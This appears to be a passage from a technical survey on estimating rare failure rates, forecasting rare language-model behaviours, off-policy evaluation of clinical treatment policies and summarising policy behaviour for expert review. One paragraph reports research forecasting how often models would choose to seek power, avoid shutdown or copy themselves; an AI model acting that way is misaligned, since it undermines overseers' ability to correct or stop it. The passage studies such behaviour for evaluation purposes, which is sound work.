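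The method can converge on whichever kind of failure it approaches first. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that estimates become less stable when failures lie in several separate regions. One remedy is to combine several distributions, so that each can cover a different region. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports that such a method accurately estimated probabilities from 1 in 100 down to 1 in 100,000, and that its advantage over older methods grew with the number of variables. It was tested on numerical examples from reliability engineering, so it may do less well on a neural network policy whose failures are scattered.

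More recent methods also search for regions that the samples have missed. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) combines importance sampling with exploration of critical regions that ordinary sampling would seldom reach. For language models, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* looks for a sampler that makes every failing output more likely by a similar factor, which keeps the importance weights stable. These approaches should reduce the chance of missing a kind of failure, but an estimate still won't show whether its samples missed a region entirely.

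### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

Importance sampling must produce some failures before it can estimate their rate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead forecasts failures from tests that produced none. Language models answer billions of queries a day, while evaluation sets usually contain hundreds or thousands, so a behaviour that never appears in testing may still appear in use.

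A model can answer the same query differently each time, so a single answer doesn't show how often the query produces an unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses 9,999 times in 10,000 is more dangerous than one it always refuses. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a query produces the behaviour the query's elicitation probability. They measure it by sampling many answers or, when the behaviour is a specific answer, by calculating that answer's probability from the model's output.

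The forecast uses only the highest values.

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in the evaluation set.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. For the ten highest scores, fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries with a higher score.
4. To forecast the worst of n queries, set S to 1/n, solve for ψ, and convert the result back to a probability.

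On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose that among 1,000 queries the tenth highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ and the highest is 10⁻⁴. From the top 1% of queries to the top 0.1%, −log₁₀ p then falls by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase, it will be 2.67 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.78 for the worst of 100,000. The model would produce the behaviour in about 1.7% of its answers to the worst of 100,000 queries, compared with 0.01% for the worst query in the test.

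A failure can also become likely over many queries even when no single query is likely to cause one. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk as well.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's models of the time, using queries that asked for instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the result for the worst query in a set of 10,000 to 90,000, then measured the larger set to check. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. Forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are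 more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, even though 72% of them were off by less than one. The other 28% must therefore have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Some of these errors may not matter much in practice, because confusing one chance in a trillion with one in a billion would rarely change a decision.

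Jones and colleagues also forecast whether a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere, depending on the instructions that set up its role. Their forecasts of the worst-case probability were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error rose to 14 points when no instructions in the evaluation set had led the model to prefer the unwanted action, which is when an evaluator most needs a forecast. The tests used multiple-choice questions, and they caution that models may behave differently in open-ended tasks.

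A line fitted to ten points is sensitive to which queries are in the evaluation set, and that set may be too small to show how the highest values grow. The experiments covered increases of at most a thousandfold, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in use would be a millionfold increase. The researchers expect the method to extend that far but could not check, because measuring the true result would take too many queries.

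The method might also work for a driving or robot policy, with a configuration in place of a query. An evaluator would run the policy many times in each configuration, with different random events, and measure how often it fails. But if nothing in the simulator or the policy is random, the policy will either always fail or never fail in a given configuration, so there are no small probabilities to extrapolate from.

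### Every rate assumes a distribution

Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries in use. They acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that people may use it in new settings. All the other estimates depend on a similar assumption. If f(x) is the probability that the policy fails from configuration x, its failure rate is

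Σ p(x)f(x),

and only f describes the policy. The frequencies p(x) describe the place where it will operate.

Suppose a driving policy fails on one in 1,000 trips that include a construction closure and on one in a million other trips. If closures occur on one trip in 10,000, the overall failure rate is about 1.1 in a million. If the company starts a freeway service and closures then occur on one trip in 100, the rate rises to about 11 in a million, although the policy has not changed.

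An evaluator can often recalculate the failure rate for a new place without running more tests, by reweighting the existing results to match how often each situation occurs there. This works only if the original test included enough runs of the situations that are more common in the new place. The evaluator can also report the rate under several plausible sets of frequencies, which people who know the task can help to choose. For example, a highway engineer may know how often crews close a lane at night, and a ward nurse may know which patients the records leave out. But a situation that nobody thinks to include gets a frequency of zero, so it adds nothing to the estimate, however often the policy would fail there.

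## Evaluating a policy from past records when it cannot be run

All the estimates so far require running the policy. For conditions such as sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, an evaluator may have only hospital records of what doctors measured, which treatments they gave and what happened next. Off-policy evaluation uses such records to estimate how well a different policy would have done. The policy that produced the records, in this case the doctors' collective decision-making, is called the behaviour policy.

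A patient's record shows only what happened after the treatment the doctor chose. If the policy would have chosen a different treatment, nobody knows how that patient would have fared. An evaluator can use the records of patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends, or estimate how well the policy would do by combining single steps from many patients' records.

### Reweighting patients

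With hospital records, importance weights have to correct for every treatment decision. Let b(a|s) be the probability that doctors give treatment a in state s, and π(a|s) the probability that the policy does.

1. Estimate b(a|s) from how often doctors gave each treatment to similar patients.
2. For each patient, calculate the weight w = ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) / b(aₜ|sₜ), where the product covers every step of the record.
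3. Multiply each patient's return by the weight, and average the results over all patients.

If the policy gives a vasopressor 60% of the time in some state and doctors give it 30% of the time, a patient's weight doubles each time they were in that state and received one. A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This makes the estimate steadier but slightly biased.

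Many policies are deterministic: they always choose the same treatment in a given state. If the doctor did something else at even one step, that patient's record gets zero weight. Suppose such a policy agrees with the doctors 80% of the time at each step, and each record has 20 steps. Only 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, of the records would match the policy at every step, leaving about 115 usable records out of 10,000. An estimated death rate of 20% would then have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points if all 10,000 counted. With 90% agreement, about 1,200 records would match, and with 70%, only 8.

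The matching records rarely count equally. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², estimates how many equally weighted patients would provide the same information. For 115 equal weights, it is 115. Suppose one of those patients received, at one step, a treatment that doctors choose 1% of the time in that state instead of 80%. That patient then counts 80 times as much as each of the others, and the effective sample size falls to about 6.

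In real studies, the effective sample size can be even lower. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation with an effective sample size of 3.33 from 2,531 intensive-care admissions. In its own tests on 500 patients, a policy that chose treatments at random had an effective sample size of 1.0, so almost the whole estimate came from one patient. *Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions*, a review of research on heart-support devices, recommends reporting the effective sample size with every estimate. Evaluators should ask for it if it is missing.

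Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, say this kind of evaluation works only if doctors have sometimes given every treatment the policy would give, and if the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. To meet the first condition, they build policies that choose only among the treatments doctors give most often in each state. In examples from sepsis and rheumatoid arthritis, these policies were estimated to do better than current practice on average, while the estimates for policies trained by reinforcement learning varied widely. However, a policy built this way can never recommend a treatment that doctors rarely try, even if it is better.

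### Combining steps from different patients

Fitted Q-evaluation trains a model q to predict the return from giving a treatment in a state and following the policy from then on. No patient's treatment has to match the policy throughout.

1. Split the records into single steps, each with a state, a treatment, a reward and the next state.
2. Train q to predict the reward from the state and treatment.
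3. For each step, calculate a new target, r + γq(s′, π(s′)), where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and π(s′) is the treatment the policy would choose there.
4. Retrain q to predict these targets, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the predictions settle.
5. Average q over the patients' first states, using the treatment the policy would choose in each.

Suppose the reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, with no discounting. Among patients with low blood pressure who received a vasopressor, 60% stabilised and 40% got worse. The policy would keep the dose steady for the stable patients, and 90% of those whose doctors did that survived. It would raise the dose for the others, and 50% of those whose doctors did that survived. The estimated survival rate under the policy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. This can be calculated even if very few patients received the policy's choice at both steps.

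The weakness is that q gives a number for every treatment, including ones no doctor gave in that state. These last numbers are guesses, and step 3 carries them back into the estimates for earlier states.

Developers sometimes skip this procedure and report the Q-values from the policy's own training, which are likely to be too high because training tends to select treatments whose values are overestimated. In a study of stroke treatment, *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) found that these Q-values were 5 to 131 times higher than the results of fitted Q-evaluation.

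### Treatments the records hardly contain

In *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026) measured how much guesses about rare treatments matter in ICU-Sepsis, a benchmark that other researchers had built from real intensive-care records. It has 713 patient states and 25 treatments, which makes 17,825 combinations. A treatment is supported in a state if doctors gave it there more than 20 times. Only 2,238 combinations, about 13%, are supported, and the benchmark's builders had to guess what happens after the rest.

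By default, an unsupported treatment in ICU-Sepsis has the average effect of the supported ones in that state (the mean rule). The software also has a terminate rule, under which any unsupported treatment kills the patient. A policy that picks treatments at random has a survival rate of 0.78 under the mean rule, about the same as the doctors, and 0.01 under the terminate rule.

Neither number is a believable estimate of how patients would fare if treated at random. Under the mean rule, the random policy does well because it in effect chooses among treatments that doctors commonly give. Under the terminate rule, nearly all its patients eventually receive an unsupported treatment and die.

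Alif and colleagues prove that the two rules still give useful bounds. No outcome is worse than death, so the terminate rule gives the lowest survival rate consistent with the supported data. The mean rule gives an upper bound if there is "no hidden benefit", meaning that giving an unsupported treatment once and then following the policy is no better than the average of the supported treatments. This assumption could fail if a rarely used drug combination worked unusually well.

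Without the assumption, the survival rate is highest if every patient who receives an unsupported treatment lives. This maximum equals the terminate-rule value plus the probability that a patient receives at least one such treatment. For the doctors, the maximum is 0.416 + 0.476 = 0.892.

The table gives the bounds for five policies. BCQ, or batch-constrained Q-learning, is a standard method for learning a policy from records.

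| Policy | Patients who receive an unsupported treatment | Lower bound | Upper bound, no hidden benefit | Upper bound, no assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using only supported treatments | 0% | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| BCQ, supported treatments only | 0% | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| BCQ, unrestricted | 13.3% | 0.705 | 0.802 | 0.838 |
| Doctors | 47.6% | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 |
| Random | 98.9% | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 |

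Even the doctors' own policy has a wide interval, because treatments that are each rare add up over a hospital stay.

A comparison is certified when one policy's lower bound is above the other's upper bound. The best supported policy beats unrestricted BCQ without any assumption, because its lower bound of 0.875 is above BCQ's upper bound of 0.838. If there is no hidden benefit, restricted BCQ narrowly beats the unrestricted version, by 0.8034 to 0.8015. But hidden benefit could add as much as 0.0367 to the unrestricted version, and about 5% of that would overturn the result. Alif and colleagues call this percentage the breakdown value. Unless hidden benefit is ruled out, no policy certifiably beats the doctors, or even the random policy.

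The researchers then compared 50 learned policies on each of 50 datasets. The bounds certified 53.5% of comparisons without the assumption, but almost all of these were between policies that used only supported treatments, where the filling-in rule makes no difference. Among comparisons that the rule could affect, the bounds certified 6.6% without the assumption and 46.3% with it. Half of the results that needed the assumption had a breakdown value of 9% or less. A ranking based on the mean rule alone would not show how many of its positions depend on filled-in data.

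Alif and colleagues checked the bounds on a sepsis simulator in which they could calculate every policy's true value. All 152,237 certified comparisons were correct, including the 41,907 that relied on the assumption. In artificial tasks designed to break the assumption, about two thirds of the comparisons that relied on it were wrong.

Those checks used the exact effects of the supported treatments. When the researchers estimated the effects from 2,000 to 10,000 simulated hospital stays, about one certified comparison in ten was wrong. Most of these errors were in comparisons between policies that used only supported treatments, so a treatment can count as supported and still have too few records to estimate its effects accurately. Confidence limits wide enough to guard against these errors covered at least 94% of the possible range, and no comparison could be certified. The researchers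 therefore recommend reporting an interval for each policy instead of a single number, and assessing the error in the supported data separately.

Leaving out a relevant fact about the patients caused more errors. Hiding which simulated patients had diabetes raised the share of certified comparisons that were wrong from 7.5% to 43.7%.

### Confounding that looks like improvement

Diabetes was a confounder in that experiment, meaning it affected both the treatment and the outcome. In hospital records, the usual concern is severity of illness. Doctors treat sicker patients more aggressively, and sicker patients die more often, so a helpful treatment can look harmful. An evaluator can correct for this by comparing equally sick patients, but only if the records contain the signs of severity that the doctors acted on.

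In Rhee's stroke study, confounding seems to have made a policy look better than the doctors. The records covered 44,894 patients from a network of 20 Korean hospitals, and the policy chose among six treatments, mostly combinations of drugs that prevent clots. The reward depended mainly on disability after three months, on a scale from 0 to 6. Fitted Q-evaluation put the policy ahead of the doctors by 0.0069. When Rhee added a penalty for early deterioration to the reward, the lead grew to 0.0101, with a p-value of 0.0002. That is only about 6% of one point on the disability scale, but it could have been mistaken for an improvement.

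A model that used only information from before treatment explained 70% of the variation in disability, so the reward largely reflected how ill patients were on arrival. Rhee replaced the outcome in the reward with the difference between actual and predicted disability, and adjusted the deterioration penalty in the same way. The lead fell to 0.0025, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). When the outcome was disability after one year, the adjustment turned a lead of 0.0133 into a deficit of 0.0004.

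Treatment cannot change how ill a patient was on arrival, so subtracting the prediction should not change the true difference between two policies. The fall therefore suggests that the fitted model had counted the effects of differences in severity as benefits of the policy. The adjustment may also have removed some real benefit, up to 27% by Rhee's estimate, but the lead would still be only about 0.0045 after correcting for that.

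The E-value, a common check for confounding, did not reveal the problem. It measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both the treatment and the outcome to explain a result away. For the lead of 0.0101 it was 18.37, high enough to seem to rule out any plausible confounder. The E-value does not test for distortion through the reward, which is how severity, a recorded factor, affected the result.

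### The vasopressin study

The OVISS study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), is an example of off-policy evaluation. Doctors usually treat septic shock with norepinephrine first, and there is little evidence on when to add a second drug, vasopressin. The study used records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals to train a policy that decides each hour whether to start vasopressin. It then evaluated the policy on several other groups of patients, including 10,217 from 227 other hospitals.

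In those hospitals, the policy would have given vasopressin to 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. It would also have started vasopressin when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine, typically 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. Weighted importance sampling estimated a higher reward for the policy than for the doctors. In a separate analysis, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when treatment matched the policy (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

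The odds ratio compares patients whose doctors acted as the policy would have with patients whose doctors did not. It does not measure what happens when a hospital adopts the policy, and there was little direct evidence about the policy's timing. Of the 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and for whom the policy also recommended it, only 338 (14%) started it in the hour the policy chose. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal on an intensive-care review site, notes that so little overlap can make the results unstable. The researchers capped the largest weights to limit this instability, but capping can add bias, and the appraisal raises the question of how many weights they had to cap. It also notes that the training method did not penalise treatments never seen in a given state.

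Confounding is a bigger concern. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, note that the data did not include antibiotics, culture results or whether doctors had controlled the source of infection. A team that starts vasopressin early may also give antibiotics early, and its patients may survive because of the antibiotics. The study's E-value was 1.46, so an unrecorded factor that raised both the chance of matching the policy and the risk of the outcome by about half could explain the whole result. Kalimouttou and colleagues themselves suggest that early vasopressin might be a sign of closer monitoring.

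The result also depended on the choice of reward. The policy lost 20 points for a death and gained 1 point for each hour of survival, plus points for improvements such as a lower norepinephrine dose. The Bottom Line calculates that, counting only death and survival time, the policy earns the same score for a patient who leaves intensive care alive after 24 hours as for one who dies there after 44. The findings lost statistical significance when the researchers weighted the parts of the reward equally or used two-hour steps. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91 and its confidence interval included 1.

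The policy beat three simple rules, but they were weak baselines. One added vasopressin only once the norepinephrine dose exceeded 0.7, although Murray and colleagues note that some doctors already add it at 0.25 to 0.5. They also compare the result with randomized trials of vasopressin and related drugs, in which the risk of death was 0.95 times the risk without these drugs (interval 0.87 to 1.04, which includes no effect). Those trials did not test the policy's timing, so they don't contradict OVISS, but they are a reason to expect a smaller benefit.

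Earlier vasopressin may still help. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah says the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomized trials before anyone uses the policy at the bedside.

### Asking clinicians about the records that matter most

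No clinician can review thousands of patient records, but an estimate may depend heavily on a few of them. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, developed a way to find these. A transition is one step of a record, from a state and treatment to the next state. If v is the estimated value of the policy, and v₋ⱼ is the estimate after removing transition j, the influence of that transition is

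|v₋ⱼ − v| / |v|.

If removing one transition lowers an estimated survival rate from 70% to 63%, its influence is 10%. The researchers derived formulas that give each transition's exact influence without refitting the model each time, and they used a threshold of 5%.

- **No transition exceeds the threshold.** The estimate appears reliable, although it could still be wrong for other reasons.
- **Some transitions exceed it.** Clinicians judge whether each one is representative, meaning that a patient in that state would probably respond to that treatment in that way. If they all are, the evaluator can have some confidence in the estimate. If not, the evaluator can remove the suspect transitions and recalculate, limit the estimate to patients who don't depend on them, or reject it.
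- **An influential transition leads to a dead end.** No similar patient received the treatment the policy would choose next, so the records cannot support an evaluation. Clinicians don't need to review the transition, but it shows what data to collect.

Gottesman and colleagues tested this method on simulated cancer patients, for whom they knew the policy's true value. The estimate was within 1% of the truth when the method flagged nothing, and off by 38% when it found a dead end. In two other cases, the method flagged transitions for review. The error was 8% when those transitions showed typical patient responses and 23% when they were obvious outliers.

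They then used records of intensive-care patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The policy recommended the treatment doctors had most often given to the 50 most similar patients. The method flagged six of the 6,863 transitions, and the researchers showed these six to an intensive-care specialist.

One of the six transitions had an influence of 29%. The patient's blood pressure seemed to drop sharply, yet nobody treated it. The patient was alert, with normal urine output and normal pressure before and after, so the specialist concluded that the reading was probably an error or a brief, unimportant dip. In another transition, a patient deteriorated suddenly but received fluids only at the next step. The specialist attributed this apparent delay to a wrong time stamp. After the researchers corrected the two records, the method no longer flagged either transition.

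A few minutes of review by a specialist was therefore enough to remove an error that had been shifting the estimate by more than a quarter. But the method tests one transition at a time, so it could miss two similar errors, because removing either would leave the other in place. It would probably also miss a confounder that affects every patient slightly. Which records it flags also depends on the estimator. When the researchers applied three versions of importance sampling to the same data, each had a different set of most influential patients.

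Preparing a dataset can introduce timing errors throughout it. Researchers usually group irregular hospital measurements into fixed intervals, often of four hours. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, examined cases in which intensive-care staff changed a patient's insulin after a glucose reading. When the reading and the change fell in the same interval, grouping reversed their apparent order more than 70% of the time, so the reading that prompted the change looked like its result.

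Policies were then trained on data from 30 simulated diabetes patients. When the data was grouped into time intervals, fitted Q-evaluation predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. Its predictions on the original data were fairly accurate. All the policies trained on four-hour intervals did worse than the simulated clinician that produced the data. An evaluator should therefore ask for records with their original times.

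### From records to patients

Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies that trained policies on past records. Of these, 45 evaluated the policies only on such records, two used a simulator, and three tested them prospectively on people. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) sets out a path from retrospective results to routine use. It begins with clinicians checking that the states, treatments and reward make medical sense, then continues through roughly these stages.

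| Stage | What happens | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Past records | Evaluators compare several off-policy estimates, including on other hospitals' patients | Rules out policies that the records can't support |
| Stress tests | They vary the reward, the patient groups and the assumptions about confounding | Shows how easily the apparent benefit disappears |
| Silent trial | The policy runs on live patient data, but staff do not see its advice | Shows whether it copes with late and missing data, and how often it disagrees with staff |
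| Limited decision support | Some clinicians see the advice and can override it | Shows how the advice changes their decisions and workload |
| Controlled trial | Researchers compare care with and without the policy | Measures whether it helps patients |
| Monitoring | The hospital tracks outcomes, overrides and changes in its patients | Shows whether the benefit lasts |

A silent trial cannot show whether the policy's advice is better than the doctors' decisions, because doctors still choose every treatment. When the policy recommends a different treatment, the outcome of that treatment is unknown, as it was in the old records. However, clinicians can review these cases as they occur, using information that the records leave out.

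Once clinicians see the advice, the trial tests the policy and the clinicians together. They may ignore good advice or follow bad advice, so safety at this stage depends partly on how well they catch unsafe recommendations. Zhao recommends specifying in advance when clinicians can override the policy and how the researchers will analyse those cases.

Randomization addresses the confounding that records cannot rule out, because the assigned treatment depends on chance rather than on the patient's condition. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes the VASSPR trial, which investigates the question OVISS raised by randomly assigning hospitals to start vasopressin at a norepinephrine-equivalent dose of either 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Clinicians can depart from the assigned strategy for individual patients. The trial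 can show whether starting earlier helps, but not whether the policy's hour-by-hour decisions are better than a fixed threshold.

Hospitals have to keep monitoring a policy after a successful trial because patients and standards of care change. If doctors follow the policy's advice, the hospital also collects fewer examples of other treatments, which makes it harder to evaluate a replacement policy from records alone.

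## Choosing which behaviour to show an expert

An evaluator may have far more recorded behaviour than anyone can watch. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 runs, and if each lasts ten seconds, that is 833 hours of recordings. A driving instructor with an hour to spare could watch about 0.1% of them, so the evaluator has to choose which runs to show.

A policy summary is a short selection or description of a policy's behaviour, made for a human reader. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 13 works that summarise a policy with sequences of its behaviour, 8 that use critical states (roughly, those where the choice of action matters a great deal) and only 2 that compare policies.

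### Random episodes and known failures

Random episodes show how the policy usually behaves, and most episodes of a good policy are uneventful. If the policy fails in one episode in 1,000, a sample of 20 random episodes has about a 2% chance of including a failure.

Known failures give an expert plenty to discuss, but someone who watches 20 crashes in a row learns only how the car crashes, not how often it does or how many similar situations it handles well. The crashes may also be very similar, as those MDPFuzz found in the CARLA driving simulator were, so 20 picked at random could be repetitive. A set of failures is also unlikely to include many dangerous situations that the policy got through, which a driving instructor would want to see.

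### States where the action matters most

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, developed a method of that name for finding decisions with a lot at stake. They define the importance of a state s as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

where the maximum and minimum are over all actions a, and Q(s, a) is the policy's own estimate of the return from taking action a in that state. The method builds a summary of five clips.

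1. Run the policy in a simulator (50 times in the original experiments) and calculate the importance of each state it meets.
2. While the summary has fewer than five clips, add a clip of the current state. Once it is full, replace the least important clip whenever a more important state comes up.
3. Make each clip 40 steps long, with 29 steps before the important state and 10 after it, so that the viewer can follow what is happening.
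4. After choosing a state, wait 50 steps before considering another, so that clips don't overlap.

The most important states are often similar to one another. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, and replaces that one if the new state is more important.

Suppose a summary has room for two clips, and a driving policy meets these four states in order, well apart.

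| State | Drive on | Brake | Change lane | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian steps out from the left | −60 | 85 | 40 | 145 |
| The car's exit is coming up | 50 | 48 | 80 | 32 |
| A pedestrian steps out from the right | −50 | 84 | 35 | 134 |
| Cones close the lane ahead | 90 | 88 | 89 | 2 |

HIGHLIGHTS adds the first two states because the summary has room. The second pedestrian then replaces the exit, since 134 is more than 32, and the expert sees two pedestrians. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the second pedestrian with the first and keeps the exit, since 134 is less than 145. But if both pedestrians had come first, they would have filled the summary, and the exit could not have replaced either of them. An evaluator can avoid this dependence on order by recording every state and choosing afterwards.

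### What the policy's own estimates hide

Neither version shows the cones. The policy rates all three actions about equally, as it would on an open road, so the state's importance is only 2. If driving on would take the car into a group of road workers, the expert needs to see this clip more than any other, but a policy that never learned that closures are dangerous will not rate them as important.

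Amir and Amir acknowledge that weak policies may not recognise the states people consider important, and suggest combining several policies' estimates of which states are important. This helps only if at least one of the policies has learned that a state is dangerous. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) uses the term "false-negative critical state" for a state that a person considers critical but the policy does not, and advises a user who meets one to take control from the policy immediately.

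To find critical states that the summary omits, an expert can list the situations they consider critical before watching it, then check which are missing. A closure, for example, may be missing because no run included one, because other states ranked higher, or because the policy's Q-values indicated no danger. The expert can find out which by setting up a closure in the simulator and checking the Q-values. Comparing estimated and actual returns also helps. If the estimated return was 90 and the actual return was −80, the expert should see that run whatever its importance score.

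The importances also depend on which actions are available. Suppose the car can steer into the crash barrier, with a value of −100 in every state. The four importances become 185, 180, 184 and 190. The cones now rank first, but only because the policy expects its highest return there. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) uses a later version of the formula, the gap in value between the best and second-best actions, which gives 45, 30, 49 and 1 with or without the barrier.

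All these versions need the policy's Q-values, so an evaluator with only black-box access cannot use them.

### The original experiments

Amir and Amir tested their method, HIGHLIGHTS, on three versions of a policy that plays Ms. Pac-Man. The versions had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes, and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Forty workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, watched clips of two versions at a time and chose which one should play on their behalf. They earned a 10-cent bonus for each correct choice. The clips were selected with HIGHLIGHTS, taken from random moments or taken from the start of play.

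The odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, enough to raise 60% correct to 78%. The odds with HIGHLIGHTS were 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. The best version took more risks early on, which may have led people who saw those early clips to prefer the weakest version. An evaluator who watches from the beginning until time runs out could make the same mistake.

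HIGHLIGHTS had a statistically significant advantage over random clips for only one of the three pairs, the versions trained for 400 and 2,000 episodes. In a second experiment with 48 workers, compared with random clips, the odds of a correct choice were 3.1 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS and 5.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which removes near-duplicates. Removing them made a significant difference only for the pair that was hardest to tell apart.

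The workers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS clearly beat random clips for one pair, but the workers were no more confident with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips. Amir and Amir suggest that people may think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it left out.

*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that early studies of this kind mainly tested whether people could tell how proficient a policy was. But an evaluator usually wants to know whether a fairly good policy makes rare but serious mistakes. Clips that show which Pac-Man player is stronger may not include those mistakes.

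### States where two policies disagree

For two good policies, the states rated as important are often the same, and so are the actions taken in them. Separate summaries of the two policies can therefore look the same even if the policies behave differently elsewhere, so Amitai and Amir look for the differences directly.

1. Run one policy, the leader, and check at every step what the other would do.
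2. When their actions differ, save the state and let the other policy take over for a few steps (5 in a video game, 10 on a simulated highway).
3. Restore the saved state and continue with the leader until the next disagreement.
4. Swap the roles and repeat, because the leader determines which states come up.

This can produce thousands of disagreements, many of them trivial, such as passing a lorry on the left or the right. To rank them, Amitai and Amir rescale each policy's Q-values to run from 0 to 1 and define V(s) as the sum of the two policies' ratings of state s. If the leader ends up in state x and the other policy in state y, the importance of the disagreement is

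|V(x) − V(y)|.

Suppose x's ratings under the two policies are 0.9 and 0.8, and y's are 0.3 and 0.4. The sums are 1.7 and 0.7, so the importance is the difference, 1.0. The choice of which side to overtake on has an importance close to zero, because both sides lead to similar outcomes.

The formula gives higher importance to disagreements where both policies rate the same outcome as better. If each policy instead rates its own end state at 0.9 and the other's at 0.4, both sums are 1.3 and the importance is zero. An expert's opinion is arguably most useful when each policy rates its own outcome as better, so an evaluator should add some of these cases separately.

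In the first of two experiments, 74 Mechanical Turk workers compared three policies for Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The best policy averaged 110,000 points and the others 55,000 and 50,000. For every pair of policies, workers who saw disagreements between the two identified the better one significantly more often than workers who saw a separate HIGHLIGHTS video of each. One of the five clips in the best policy's HIGHLIGHTS video showed the frog leaping between logs, and some workers concluded from it that the policy was indecisive.

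The second experiment gave a weaker result. Another 45 workers watched highway driving policies with different rewards and judged which traits were stronger in each, such as keeping a distance from other cars. Showing disagreements helped significantly in only one of the two comparisons, mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips for one policy happened to show it only in the bottom lane.

An outside evaluator judging one policy can compare it with a reference policy or an earlier version. The comparison will not reveal a danger that neither policy has learned about, because both will keep driving.

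### Judging an updated policy

A developer who has repaired a policy will naturally want to show that the old failures are gone. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested what people conclude from such evidence. The 280 participants, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, each corrected the actions of a policy that collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a small board. After each of five rounds, the system proposed a new policy that fitted the corrections, and warned that updates could make things worse.

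One group received only a notice of the update. The others watched the old and new policies side by side, on the board they had just corrected, on a random board, or on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. They then chose which policy to keep.

When the new policy was worse overall, people who saw the corrected board chose correctly 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance, while those who saw the board with the largest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time. The corrected board was better only for judging whether the update had helped on that same board. Both groups were about equally satisfied with their boards, so asking experts whether a summary was helpful would not have revealed the problem.

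This matters for policies like the retrained walker, which gained at least as many new failures as it lost. An expert who watched only the old failures again would have seen mostly improvements.

Showing an expert only the board with the largest difference can also mislead them. If an update is slightly worse on 17 boards and much better on one, the expert will see only the board where it improved. Showing several boards, including some where the new policy does worse, would reduce this risk.

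### Written descriptions

A language model can read far more of a policy's logs than a person can watch. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) turned every observation and action from 50 episodes into text and asked GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, to describe the policy's behaviour. The system writes ten summaries, measures how far each is in meaning from the average of all ten, and picks the one that ranks fifth by this distance, because summaries near the average tend to be too general and distant ones too specific. When logs are too long for the model to read at once, *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) summarises the parts and then combines the summaries.

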